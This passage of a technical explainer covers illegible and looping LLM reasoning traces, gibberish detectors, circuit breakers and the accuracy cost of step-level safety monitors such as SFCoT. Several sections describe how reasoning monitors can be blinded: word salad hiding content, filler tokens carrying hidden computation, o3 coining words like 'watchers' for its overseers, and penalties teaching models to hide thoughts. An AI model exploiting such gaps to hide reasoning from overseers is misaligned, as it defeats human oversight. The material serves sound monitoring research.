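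Jose also tested whether the unreadable text helped the model answer, by cutting traces at a legibility threshold and having the model answer from what remained. Accuracy dropped by 53%, which Jose took as a sign that the illegible parts contribute to the answer. But the cut also shortens the trace, and a model that loses part of its reasoning will often do worse whatever that part contained. A fairer test would also cut fully readable traces by the same amount and compare the drops in accuracy.

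### The same model on another host

DeepSeek-R1's weights are public, so many companies host copies of it. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a research note by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist, repeated Jose's R1 experiment with the same code and judge, but used the copy hosted by Novita instead of the one hosted by Targon. Both experiments used 100 science questions from GPQA-Diamond, with the answer choices removed.

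| | Targon (original) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The note's summary gives the Novita mean as 2.30. No Novita trace scored above 5, and the judge's comments described text with that score as "moderately legible". Jose's paper reported that 29.4% of traces scored above 7, but nostalgebraist could not reproduce that figure from the published data and got the 20.3% in the table. The gap between the hosts is large with either percentage.

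Most of the gibberish in the R1 results therefore seems to come from the way Targon ran the model. Both hosts apparently stored the weights in the same compressed 8-bit format, so compression alone doesn't explain it. The difference in error rates supports this reading. On questions whose original traces averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of the Targon answers were wrong, against 48% of the Novita answers. That gap is probably exaggerated because these were the questions on which Targon's traces were worst, but Novita was also more accurate overall. Some uncertainty remains because DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own API, so neither host can be compared with an official version.

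Jose found the rerun convincing and conceded that the paper does not support some of its conclusions, but defended the narrower claim that garbled reasoning might help a model even if clear reasoning would help it more. In a separate test with 100 samples for each of 100 questions, Jose had found little overall relation between legibility and correctness. Jose also thought that the Qwen results depended less on the host, but was not confident. Until someone repeats the truncation test on a host known to run the model properly, the 53% figure is weak evidence that gibberish helps the model.

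### Shorthand, residue or a fault

Faulty serving is one of three main explanations for illegible traces. It predicts that the gibberish will change with the host and that answers will get worse, and both happened with R1. It is a poor explanation for OpenAI's models because they show odd language even in OpenAI's own tests. A fault that scrambles token choice should also produce different nonsense each time, but these models keep using the same few words.

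Another possibility is that the model has developed a private shorthand. OpenAI tracked o3 through part of its training and found that the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common in its traces. The model also increasingly used them to refer to whatever was grading or overseeing it from outside the task's scenario. The words therefore seem to have a meaning, but reviewers noticed it only after extensive manual reading.

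Other favourite words are harder to interpret. *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans find it harder and harder to understand AI"; Techno 之王, 2026) reports a podcast interview with Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, a safety organisation that has read many of OpenAI's traces. Schoen estimated that words such as "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade" keep roughly their English meaning about a third of the time and are otherwise too vague to interpret. "Craft" seemed to have a clearer use, marking where the model puts together its message to the user. This is one reader's informal estimate, but it suggests that a single trace can mix shorthand with words that have no function.

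Those idle words may be residue from reinforcement learning. If training rewards only the final answer, it makes everything in a successful trace more likely, including words that contributed nothing. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains of Thought* quotes Meta's report on CWM, a coding model. In CWM's training, gibberish usually lowered rewards and faded early, but it could increase later when some traces containing it happened to succeed. This fits the residue explanation well, but it also fits the shorthand explanation, because training would also reinforce gibberish that helped the model reach the answer.

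Meaningless text can also help a model answer correctly. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models irrelevant filler tokens before they answered synthetic reasoning problems. Accuracy rose for many of the models, by up to 13 points, presumably because each extra token gives a model another round of computation. So even a large drop in accuracy after removing gibberish would not show that the gibberish was a code. A better experiment would replace the garbled passage with random words of the same total length. If accuracy didn't fall, the original words probably carried no meaning.

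The evidence suggests that the cause differs between models. It is probably faulty serving in R1 and drifting vocabulary in OpenAI's models, the latter probably mixed with residue, though nobody has measured how much of each there is. Jose also raised the possibility of steganography, meaning messages deliberately hidden in the text, but all of these results can be explained without it.

### How a loop begins

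Loops are easier to study than word salad because researchers can produce them on demand. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models on competition maths at several temperatures. Temperature sets how randomly each token is chosen, and at 0 the software always picks the most probable one. Every model looped at low temperature. The smallest Qwen distillation of R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, did so in 76% of its responses, compared with 37% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

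Student models also looped more often than their teachers. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping.

Their explanation is that a student model hedges when it can't tell which step comes next. Suppose that the teacher restates an earlier fact with probability p and otherwise takes the correct next step, and that the student cannot distinguish this step from n − 1 others. The best the student can do in training is to give

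- probability p to restating the fact
- probability (1 − p)/n to each of the n possible steps

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, restating the fact has a 30% probability and each of the five useful steps has 14%. At temperature 0 the student therefore restates the fact every time, though the teacher moves on 70% of the time. In one trace, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to pair letters into two-letter words and kept repeating that each word is a sorted pair. When QwQ-32B took over just before the final loop, it made substantial progress. Raising the temperature breaks up such loops, but the model still gives the useful step too little probability, so its traces stay longer than necessary.

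A trace can also start looping before it repeats itself word for word. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 tasks that tend to provoke loops, including long division and logical paradoxes. They grouped the sentences of each looping trace by their hidden states and found that the trace was already cycling through the same groups while its wording still varied. These loops typically begin when the model can't solve the problem but doesn't stop, and writes one sentence after another starting with "But" or "Wait".

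Loops of whole statements occur mainly in reasoning models. A 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation fell into them on 37% of the tasks, while an ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size never did. Loops of digits were common in both. Duan and colleagues see no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues, but Duan's figures are more mixed. The total looping rate fell from 62% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation of R1 to 50% in the 32-billion-parameter one, but stayed at around 30% across three sizes of Qwen3. Size may matter mainly when a model is trained to copy a much stronger one.

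Once a model is repeating itself, the repeated text seems to carry very little meaning. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) use "word salad" to mean paragraphs that are almost identical in meaning to earlier ones. They cut the traces of a 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation where the repetition began. Accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 89.8% to 78.2%, but a short prompt to continue restored it to 89.7%, so the model could finish without the repeated paragraphs once it was prompted to.

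### Why a loop does not end

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, worked out when a model that is already looping can still escape. Take a loop of L tokens that the model has written n times, and let qᵢ be the probability that the software picks the loop's token at position i of the next copy. The chance of completing that copy is

Q(n) = q₁ · q₂ · … · q_L

and the chance of completing m more copies is

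Q(n) · Q(n + 1) · … · Q(n + m − 1)

If the software samples from the model's full distribution, every factor is below 1 and escape is always possible. But most software first discards unlikely tokens. A common rule, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a threshold π, such as 0.9. If the loop's next token alone has a probability of at least π, the software keeps only that token, and the position is locked. If all L positions are locked, the loop can end only at the length limit.

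Suppose a loop has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 95%. With full sampling, the model has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of repeating the loop once more and about a 1 in 29,000 chance of repeating it ten more times. With top-p at 0.9, it is certain to repeat the loop ten more times.

Probabilities this high are normal in a loop, because each repetition makes the next one more likely. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in a small model by making one in every thousand training examples a looping trace. Duan and colleagues report that a looping model attends mostly to the first few tokens and the most recent ones, so when the recent text is all repetition, it has little else to continue from.

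Chen and Wang measured the effect by giving 11 models up to 200 copies of the same passage. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages were still locked over the last ten copies, depending on the model. With top-p off, none were. But turning top-p off helped much less in practice. At a temperature of 0.6, Qwen3-4B still looped to the limit in 53 of 360 structured texts, such as tables and lists, compared with 59 under its default settings. Turning top-p off gives the model only a very small chance of escaping a loop, which helps little when it has only 3,000 tokens.

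Penalties for repetition can reopen the exit, but only if they grow large enough. If a penalty can lower the score of the loop's token by at most D, that token still locks once its probability reaches

σ(ln(π / (1 − π)) + D)

where σ again squashes a number into the range from 0 to 1. With π = 0.9 and D = 2, this is 98.5%, which a looping model can easily exceed.

DRY, a penalty widely used by people who run models on their own computers, grows with the length of the repeated passage. To protect formatting, it stops measuring at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, so loops made of short lines never trigger a large penalty. When six tokens separated these marks, 61% of the locked passages stayed locked under DRY, but with eight tokens only 0.2% did. Chen and Wang's remedy counts how often a passage has recurred, whatever its length. When this count replaced DRY's measure, one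 text in 1,800 looped to the limit.

### Unreadable text and the harm monitor

A harm monitor cannot assess unreadable text, and its score may not show that it has failed. A classifier trained on ordinary prose looks for harmful content, and word salad contains none that it would recognise. If the trace in the drug-test example broke down into nonsense just before the methods, the monitor's score might fall as if the model had switched to refusing. The model may also be doing useful computation when its trace has no visible content. Baherwani and colleagues found that filler tokens helped Claude Opus 4.5 satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition without losing accuracy on its main task, and a monitor would have seen only filler in the trace.

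Halting every unreadable trace, on the other hand, would stop too many. A monitor that stopped QwQ-32B-Preview whenever it changed language would have interrupted more than three-quarters of its responses to the Chinese maths problems. A monitor that halted traces with clipped grammar would stop useful shorthand. Circuit breakers, a kind of safety training, are designed to make a model's output incoherent when it starts to produce something harmful, so incoherent text can mean that a safeguard is working.

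The response should therefore depend on the kind of strange text. An operator can cut a loop and ask the model to finish, with little loss. A mixed-language trace needs a monitor that can read both languages. For word salad from an open model, the easiest check is to run the same prompt on another host, because the R1 rerun shows that a hosting fault is easy to mistake for a property of the model.

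If the text is still unreadable after that, the operator should treat the trace as unmonitored. The operator can let the agent keep reasoning, but a separate check should approve its actions before they take effect. Even a readable trace gives limited assurance. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), the text of a correct response reveals hardly anything about which steps influenced the answer.

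## How do rule-based gibberish detectors work, and where do they fail?

Rule-based gibberish detectors check the form of a reasoning trace, such as whether a passage repeats an earlier one or how probable its tokens were. They need no training and very little computing power, so an operator can run them on every token. Most of their errors occur because they check only form, so they can flag useful reasoning that repeats itself and miss useless reasoning that is fluent.

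### Searching for an earlier copy

The simplest rule stops the model as soon as it repeats a passage exactly. Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *x1*, use such a rule on models that they trained to choose which language to reason in. After each new token, the software takes the last B characters and searches for them in everything the model wrote before. If T is the generated text and |T| its length in characters, the software stops the model when

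|T| ≥ 2B, and the last B characters of T also occur within its first |T| − B characters

Text counts as a repeat if T contains a single earlier copy of it, however far back. T does not include the user's prompt, so the model can copy a formula from the question once, but a second copy counts as a repeat.

Suppose that B is 20 and the model is on its way to writing this:

"2x + 6 = 14, so x = 4. Let me check that. 2x + 6 = 14, so x = 4. Yes. Now find y."

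Once the model has written the equation again, the last 20 characters of its output match part of the first sentence, and the software halts it. The model has solved for x and checked the result, but it has not solved for y. The published algorithm then returns the unfinished text, so the user gets no answer.

With a larger block, the software would not stop this trace. With B at 200, it would still catch an exact loop of 60 characters, but only after 440 characters, during the eighth copy. However, it would also stop a model that reprints a long function to correct the line after it, and it would miss a loop in which the model numbers its attempts, because the number changes in every copy and no block of 200 characters recurs.

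Counting in characters also makes the rule uneven across languages. Twenty characters are three or four words of English but can be a whole sentence of Chinese. If the operator uses the same value of B for both, a repeated passage must contain many more words in Chinese than in English before it triggers the rule.

### Hashing token sequences

Searching the whole text again after every token is wasteful when traces run to tens of thousands of tokens. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TrimR*, avoid this with a rolling hash, which turns the latest w tokens into a single number that the software can update cheaply. Each token already has a numerical ID. In the standard form of the method, the hash of a window with IDs a₁ to a_w is

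H = a₁·bʷ⁻¹ + a₂·bʷ⁻² + … + a_w

where b is a fixed base, and the software keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large number. When a new token arrives, the software subtracts the oldest term, multiplies by b and adds the new ID. With a base of 10 and a window of three, the IDs 4, 7 and 2 give 472. If the next ID is 5, the new hash is (472 − 400)·10 + 5 = 725. A hash that has occurred before suggests a repeated sequence. Two different sequences can occasionally share a hash, so careful software compares the tokens themselves before it acts.

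The detector is part of TrimR, a system from Huawei that shortens reasoning. Lin and colleagues added it because raising the temperature often failed to stop loops, especially in long outputs and in models with compressed weights. TrimR responds to a loop more gently than x1 does. If the model is still thinking, the software inserts a sentence that begins "I think I already thought for a long time" and tells the model to deduce the answer from what it has written. If the loop is in the final answer, the software ends the response.

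Lin and colleagues tested the detector on a 32-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, using the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. It flagged repetition on 29 of them. Token use fell by 21% and total running time by 22%, while accuracy rose from 44.4% to 45.4%. Most of the stops came late in the trace, when the model had got stuck.

That is good evidence that the detector does little harm overall, but it does not give a false-alarm rate. A model stuck in a loop often runs to the length limit without answering, so stopping it can only help on that question. If the detector rescued six such questions and spoiled four on which the model was making progress, accuracy would still rise by the same one percentage point.

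### Counting repeated phrases

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Rules based on n-grams tolerate some repetition and act only when there is too much of it. One common measure is

repetition = 1 − (number of different n-grams) / (number of all n-grams)

The loop "So x is 4. Let me check", written three times, has 19 three-word sequences, of which 7 are different, so its repetition is 63%. The trace that checked one equation has 24 sequences, of which 17 are different (counting each number and symbol as a word), so its repetition is 29%. A threshold of 40% would therefore stop the loop but not the check. But if the model wrote "Once more" after its first check and repeated the equation a third time, repetition would reach 45% and the rule would stop that trace too.

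Other rules count how often any one n-gram occurs. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) tested a filter that flags a text if some n-gram repeats more than five times. The test used 50 looping outputs from models that handle images as well as text:

| Length of n-gram | Looping outputs caught |
|---|---|
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 6 | 48% |
| 7 | 36% |

Even the best setting missed 16 of the 50 loops. These loops were provoked deliberately, so the filter might do better on loops that arise naturally. The table doesn't report false alarms, which are probably most common with short n-grams. A long mathematical trace can easily contain "x is equal" more than five times without looping.

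Developers often combine several of these rules when they choose training data. *Minerva* (2026), which trains models to analyse cyber threats, applies n-gram thresholds and searches for repeated windows and near-duplicate sentences. It applies these rules only to correct responses of at least 30 tokens, and a small learned classifier then picks the best of those that pass. So a correct answer doesn't guarantee a readable trace. *Olmo 3* (2025) also reports that some open reasoning models repeat themselves on a huge scale before answering correctly. Its search found mass repetition in 0.1% of responses from QwQ.

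The R1 distillation, by contrast, repeated itself on 15% of the GPQA questions. The two figures come from different detectors and different prompts, but they suggest that halting on such a rule would be much more accurate on some models than on others. Where one response in a thousand loops, a rule with a 1% false-alarm rate would stop about ten good traces for every bad one. On the distilled model, most of the traces the same rule stopped would be bad.

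### Token probabilities, too high or too low

Text matching can miss loops that vary their wording. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on an open reasoning model, instead describes a rule based on token probabilities, which rise towards 1 in a loop. During reinforcement learning, generation stops if 3,000 consecutive tokens each have a probability above 0.99. The rule was meant to protect training, which very long repetitive responses were making unstable.

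Ordinary prose almost never produces such a run, because at many points several words would fit, but copying can. If a model reproduces a long file and 99.9% of the tokens have a probability above 0.99, a given stretch of 3,000 tokens has about a 5% chance of triggering the rule, assuming that the exceptions are independent. At 99.99%, the chance is 74%. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that false positives would be most likely when a coding agent is asked to rewrite a large file with one small change.

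The rule also misses some of the locked loops that Chen and Wang studied. With top-p at 0.9, a locked loop can contain a token whose probability stays at 0.95, so the count restarts each time the loop repeats and never reaches 3,000. The software can catch these loops if it reads the probabilities after top-p has discarded the alternatives, because every locked token then has a probability of 1. Even then, the rule needs 3,000 tokens to trigger, which is far too many to let through if they describe a harmful method.

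Word salad has the opposite signature, because its tokens are improbable given what came before. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N )

A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Fluent text has a low perplexity, and random words have a very high one.

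In May 2026, the documentation for PRIME-RL, Prime Intellect's open-source reinforcement learning software, described a filter of this kind. The filter flagged an attempt as gibberish if the average log-probability of its tokens fell below a threshold, which is equivalent to its perplexity exceeding a limit. A separate filter flagged heavy n-gram repetition, which the gibberish filter would miss because looping text has very low perplexity.

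Average perplexity over a whole trace can hide a short collapse. Suppose a 3,000-token trace contains 100 tokens of word salad, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the rest has a perplexity of 1.35. The perplexity of the whole trace is then only 1.68, while over those 100 tokens alone it is 1,000. A monitor that has to catch the collapse as it happens should therefore measure perplexity over a short window.

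The result also depends on which model supplies the probabilities. Using the reasoning model's own probabilities takes no extra computation, but a model that has drifted into a private vocabulary may assign high probability to its odd words. A separate language model would assign those words low probability, but it would do the same for a rare language or a page of chemical formulas, so no single threshold suits all of these texts.

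### Re-checking that looks like a loop

The clearest evidence that repetition rules also flag useful reasoning comes from *rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The Microsoft researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems using Python code. The training software kept 16 of the model's 32 attempts at each problem. Among the correct attempts, it favoured those with fewer coding errors and cleaner formatting.

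The team also tried selecting correct attempts for the 16 less often if they contained repeated n-grams, following a method from Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning. This harmed the model's reasoning scores and average response length, though the report gives no figures for either. When Shang and colleagues examined the flagged attempts, they found that the rule could not reliably separate bad repetition from good reasoning. For example, the model might verify a result by calling the same piece of code twice with different inputs, which produces two nearly identical calls.

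A detector that searches for repeated blocks of text can stop a model that is only checking its work. In one published trace, the model's program had counted 24 valid ways to colour a grid. The model then rechecked the problem's rules, found nothing wrong with its code and announced that it would run the same program again to be sure. A second run of unchanged code adds little, but a person reviewing the trace would hardly call it gibberish. If the model printed the program again to run it, the detector would match the earlier copy and stop the model.

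The experiment changed which attempts the model learned from but did not halt the model during use, so the drop in scores doesn't measure how a halt would affect performance. The misclassification applies more directly to halting, since an n-gram rule treats a repeated tool call the same way during training and use. An operator who wants to stop loops in an agent could at least count a call as a repeat only if its arguments and results are both unchanged.

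### Dropping flagged traces from training

Deleting gibberish from training can fail to stop a model from producing it, because removing an attempt puts no pressure on the model to avoid it. The pseudonymous blogger kalomaze argues in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs* that deletion makes training differ from use. Nobody removes the model's bad attempts when people use it, so it should learn from all the attempts it might really make.

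The problem shows up in the arithmetic of a common training method, which has the model attempt one task several times and credits each attempt with its reward minus the group's average. Suppose five of ten attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other five end in loops and get 0.

| Treatment of the loops | Credit for each correct attempt | Credit for each loop |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
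| Delete them before taking the average | 1 − 1 = 0 | None |
| Delete them after taking the average | +0.5 | None |

If the software deletes the looping attempts before taking the average, the model learns nothing from this problem and may go on looping half the time. Deleting them after taking the average still rewards the correct attempts, but no longer trains the model directly against looping. kalomaze criticises that version too, because the deleted attempts still affect the average.

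The post is mainly about deleting attempts that are too long, and kalomaze admits that its main example has several possible explanations. Shang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When they left out attempts that hit the length limit, the share of overlong attempts rose. They suspect that many of these attempts were repetitive and that the model kept producing them because it got no negative feedback. When they instead kept the attempts and gave them a negative reward, the model soon became less repetitive.

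Prime Intellect's software has changed in a way that fits this argument, though the company may have had other reasons. The May 2026 documentation describes its gibberish and repetition filters as dropping attempts. In June, *feat(orchestrator): add penalize action for gibberish/repetition filters* (anravich13-cloud, 2026), a proposed code change, noted that by default both filters only recorded what they found. It would have added an option to lower the reward of flagged attempts to a chosen value (−1 by default) before the software averages the group's rewards. By November, Prime Intellect's algorithms guide described filtering only for samples that carry no training signal.

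A model can avoid a penalty on repeated n-grams by finishing sooner or by rewording each repetition. Rewording would turn an exact loop into a near-repetition that the rule can't detect, much as a penalty on harmful thoughts can teach a model to hide them.

The argument about training and use assumes that the filter is gone once people start using the model, which limits how far it applies to halting. If a company runs the same repetition rule in training and in its live service, it removes much of the difference between the two. The difference returns for an open model, because whoever downloads the weights may run them without the rule.

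### Gibberish that counts as a refusal

For one kind of safety training, gibberish is the intended result. Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. The method trains a model on harmful and harmless texts and compares its hidden states with those of the original model. Write h for a hidden state of the model in training and h₀ for the original model's hidden state at the same point. Training then minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

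- on harmful text, max(0, cos(h, h₀))
- on harmless text, ‖h − h₀‖

The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The harmful term therefore pushes the model's internal state away from the one that would have produced the harmful text, while the harmless term keeps everything else as it was. When a model trained this way starts to write harmful text, its state moves to a region with no sensible continuation, and the text often breaks down. The model can stop partway through a harmful answer without a separate monitor.

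Evaluating a model like this is awkward because it may withhold an answer without saying no. The circuit-breaker evaluation counted refusals by searching for keywords, such as typical phrases of apology, and by measuring perplexity. Including perplexity is reasonable because a keyword search alone would count a gibberish reply to a harmless request as an answer, making the model seem more helpful than it is.

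But perplexity brings errors in both directions. Take an invented test with 1,000 harmless requests:

| What happened | Number | Keywords alone | Keywords and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model declined in plain words | 20 | Refusal | Refusal |
| The answer became word salad | 30 | Answer | Refusal |
| The answer became a loop | 10 | Answer | Answer |
| A good answer in code or a rare language had a high perplexity | 15 | Answer | Refusal |
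| An ordinary good answer | 925 | Answer | Answer |

The model failed the user 60 times, a rate of 6.0%. Keywords alone give an estimate of 2.0%. Keywords and perplexity together give 6.5%, which is close only because the two remaining errors nearly cancel out. In a test with more loops and less code, the combined method would underestimate the failure rate.

Counting gibberish as refusal can overstate a model's safety on harmful requests. If an answer gives three usable steps and then collapses into gibberish, its perplexity may be high enough to count as a refusal, even though the user has the three steps. A judge that looks for dangerous vocabulary could make the opposite error and mark pure gibberish as harmful. A fairer evaluation would report plain refusals and breakdowns separately and judge the readable part of every broken answer for harm.

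The difference between a refusal and gibberish also matters to users. Someone who reads a plain refusal knows the model has declined and can rephrase the question, while someone who gets word salad may think the service is faulty and try again. An operator could use a gibberish detector to replace broken text with an ordinary refusal, as long as they still log which answers were gibberish.

### When a rule triggers a halt

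Most of these rules come from work on training data or on saving computation, and their errors have different consequences when an operator uses them to halt a model or issue a refusal. Some of the risks below have direct evidence, while others are inferred from how the rules work.

| Risk | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping useful re-checking | Two similar tool calls with different inputs | Measured in training, where Shang and colleagues saw lower reasoning scores; inferred for halts |
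| Missing a loop | A long sentence that repeats only a few times | Measured; *LingoLoop Attack* found that n-gram filters missed 32% to 64% of loops |
| Stopping code, tables or formulas | A program with many nearly identical lines | Inferred |
| Stopping rare languages, mixed languages or shorthand | A Chinese trace with English technical terms | Inferred, though researchers have measured how often some models mix languages |
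| Missing fluent nonsense | Well-formed sentences that have no bearing on each other | Inferred |
| Taking decay for harm | A refusal after a loop in a harmless trace | Inferred |

A language rule that is reasonable for filtering training data can be a bad rule for halting a model. *Olmo 3* removed any training response in which at least 5% of the characters were Chinese, because the model was meant to reason in English. In a public service, the same rule would halt the model when a student asked for a translation into Chinese, or when any user wrote in Chinese.

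Fluent nonsense is the hardest case for rules that check only the form of the text. A model might write that the triangle has three sides, that the invoice is therefore late, and that the answer must be 12. Each sentence is grammatical, nothing repeats, and no token is very improbable. A stricter perplexity threshold would not help much, because it would stop formulas and unusual names long before it stopped nonsense like this. The rules also fail to detect a clearly written harmful method.

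Confusing decay with harm is easier to avoid, because it depends on what the software does after a flag. Suppose the nurse's question about false positives leads to a trace that keeps repeating one medicine's name. If the repetition rule shares a stop signal with the harm monitor, the software prints a refusal, and the nurse concludes that the question was forbidden. The operator's records then wrongly show another harmful request. With separate signals, the software can treat the loop as a technical fault and ask the model to finish, as TrimR does.

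Another reason to hesitate before cutting text that is illegible but not looping is that it is still unclear whether such text sometimes helps the model.

### Detectors that learn or read

Detectors that take meaning into account can correct some of these errors, but they are harder to deploy. Word Salad Chopper applies a linear probe at the end of each paragraph to predict whether the paragraph merely repeats the meaning of earlier ones, so it can catch reworded loops that an exact search misses. Like other probes, it needs access to the model's internals and separate training for each model. It may also share the rules' main weakness. A paragraph that checks an earlier result is often close to it in meaning, so the detector's quality depends on whether its training examples distinguish checking from mere repetition.

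TrimR's second component judges re-checking more directly, by reading the text. When the reasoning model starts a new line of thought with a word such as "But" or "Alternatively", a small language model checks whether the last few sentences of the previous thought contain an answer and, if so, whether it agrees with the previous answer. After three matching answers in a row, the software prompts the reasoning model to finish. The model can therefore check its result once without being stopped, and a change of answer resets the count.

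On 684 pairs of neighbouring thoughts from mathematics traces, the small model's judgement matched the human label in 87.9% of cases. Lin and colleagues limited the computation by showing the model only 200 to 400 tokens at a time. But the method requires questions with short answers that can be compared, so it would be of little use for an essay or for a trace about whether to comply with a request.

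The Reasoning Safety Monitor covers a wider range of faults because it classifies reasoning steps using nine types of error. It could in principle flag the triangle and the invoice, which every rule about form would miss. Its accuracy on individual steps is 84% to 85%, which is impressive for such a broad task but too low for a monitor that halts the model at the first flag.

When a low-compute rule flags a point to stop, a detector that reads the text could also confirm the stop, as FreoStream's second check does for a streaming guard. This can't catch what the rule misses, so catching fluent nonsense still requires a detector that reads every step or a check on the final answer.

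The operator must also decide when to tell the model about a flag. Software can insert a warning while the model is still reasoning, or let it finish and then ask for a repair. A warning during reasoning saves the most computation and can stop a loop that would otherwise never end. But a false warning stays in the context, and the model may abandon a correct line of thought to fix a fault that doesn't exist. If the repair comes afterwards, the software can compare the original answer with the repaired one and keep the better version.

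This is a reason to act on some flags sooner than others. An exact loop that has repeated many times is strong evidence of a fault and may continue until the length limit, so the software should step in at once. A suspicious phrase count or a patch of high perplexity is weaker evidence. If the application hides the trace and the model can't act before it answers, the operator loses little by letting the model finish and checking the result.

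## What do these interventions cost in answer quality?

A monitor that stops or rewrites reasoning will sometimes do so on a harmless request. The damage takes four forms, and each needs its own test:

| Cost | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The software cuts a calculation before its last step | Accuracy on maths, code or exam questions |
| Refusal of a harmless request | The nurse gets no answer about false positives | Refusal rate on harmless requests that look harmful |
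| Vague or broken text | The nurse gets general advice that names no medicines | Quality ratings by people or a language model |
| Delay | The user waits while a guard checks each step | Seconds, or tokens generated before the user sees text |

Most studies of these methods report accuracy on maths, where a loss of quality is easiest to measure. But these results, including SafeThink's MathVista score, provide little evidence about the nurse's case.

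### How SFCoT scores a step

*SFCoT* is a useful case because it compares two replacements and still loses accuracy on maths. It gives each reasoning step tᵢ three safety scores between 0 and 1, where 1 is fully safe. The lexical score comes from a list of sensitive words and some fixed patterns. A small neural network supplies the semantic score, which is meant to catch evasive phrasing. The policy score judges the step in the context of the whole trace, to detect a harmful plan spread over several innocent-looking steps. The total is

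S(tᵢ) = 0.3 · lexical + 0.5 · semantic + 0.2 · policy

Suppose a step in the drug-test trace hints at a way to cheat but uses no listed words. With invented scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, the weighted total is 0.27 + 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.53.

What happens next depends on which of three bands the total falls into:

- In the safe band, the model continues.
- In the unsafe band, below a threshold τ, the software truncates the reasoning and stops generation.
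- In the grey zone between them, the software writes several paraphrases of the step and scores each one. If the scores vary too much, it rewrites the step. If repeated attempts fail, it falls back on a warning.

The paper gives no values for the thresholds. If the grey zone ran from 0.4 to 0.8, the step above would fall inside it.

The paraphrases test whether a step is safe whatever its wording, since an attacker may have chosen words that slip past the scorer. But harmless steps can also fail this test. When the nurse's trace lists prescription medicines, the word list might give it 0.2 while the other two scores are 0.9, for a total of 0.69, again in the grey zone. A paraphrase that says "some medicines" instead of naming them could raise the lexical score to 1 and the total to 0.93. The software might then rewrite a good step because of variation that comes from the word list alone.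 The low weight on policy creates the opposite risk, because a step with perfect lexical and semantic scores gets 0.8 even if its policy score is 0.

### Truncating or rewriting

*SFCoT* tested the method on Qwen3-8B with 195 attack prompts. Without protection, 58.97% of the attacks succeeded. A filter on the final answer reduced this to 45.13%, and the full method reduced it to 12.31%. When the method truncated grey-zone steps instead of rewriting them, the rate was 13.85%.

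Those last two figures correspond to 24 and 27 prompts, so rewriting stopped three more attacks than truncation. Even in the best case for rewriting, where truncation failed on the same 24 prompts plus three others, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.25. On this evidence, the two are about equally safe. The evidence for the paraphrase check is stronger, since attacks succeeded on 36 prompts (18.46%) without it.

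The difference in quality is much larger. A language model rated the usefulness and naturalness of the output from 1 to 5, and gave 4.6 with rewriting and 2.1 with truncation. That is a strong reason to rewrite, since rewriting doesn't seem to reduce safety. The paper doesn't specify which prompts produced the rated outputs. It also gives no score for Qwen3-8B without SFCoT, so the ratings don't show how much rewriting lowers quality.

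### A 91.2% that hides many errors

*SFCoT* reports that the method preserves 91.2% of the model's utility, the average accuracy with the method divided by the average without it. The same results look worse as wrong answers:

| Test | Accuracy without SFCoT | Accuracy with SFCoT | Share preserved | Increase in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 76.89% | 69.84% | 90.8% | 31% |
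| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 89.84% | 82.67% | 92.0% | 71% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 69.80% | 63.28% | 90.7% | 22% |

GSM8K keeps the largest share of its original accuracy but also has the largest relative increase in errors. Its test set has 1,319 problems, according to *TERM* (2026), so a drop of 7.17 points means about 95 fewer correct answers.

If the interventions caused the drop, they turned right answers into wrong ones on at least 7% of these harmless problems. The true figure could be higher, because the interventions may also have corrected some wrong answers, which would offset some of the losses. The paper suggests that some test prompts contain potential safety risks, which the method filters or rewrites. That could explain part of the loss on MMLU, which includes medicine and law, but it is an unlikely explanation for the loss on word problems about apples and bus fares.

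Repeated checking is a more likely cause. If a typical trace has ten steps and the errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.74% per step would disturb 7.2% of traces. The drop could also come from something other than the safety decisions, such as the software that splits the trace into steps. Knowing how often SFCoT intervened on GSM8K would settle the question, but the paper reports only accuracy.

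### Answering with little or no thinking

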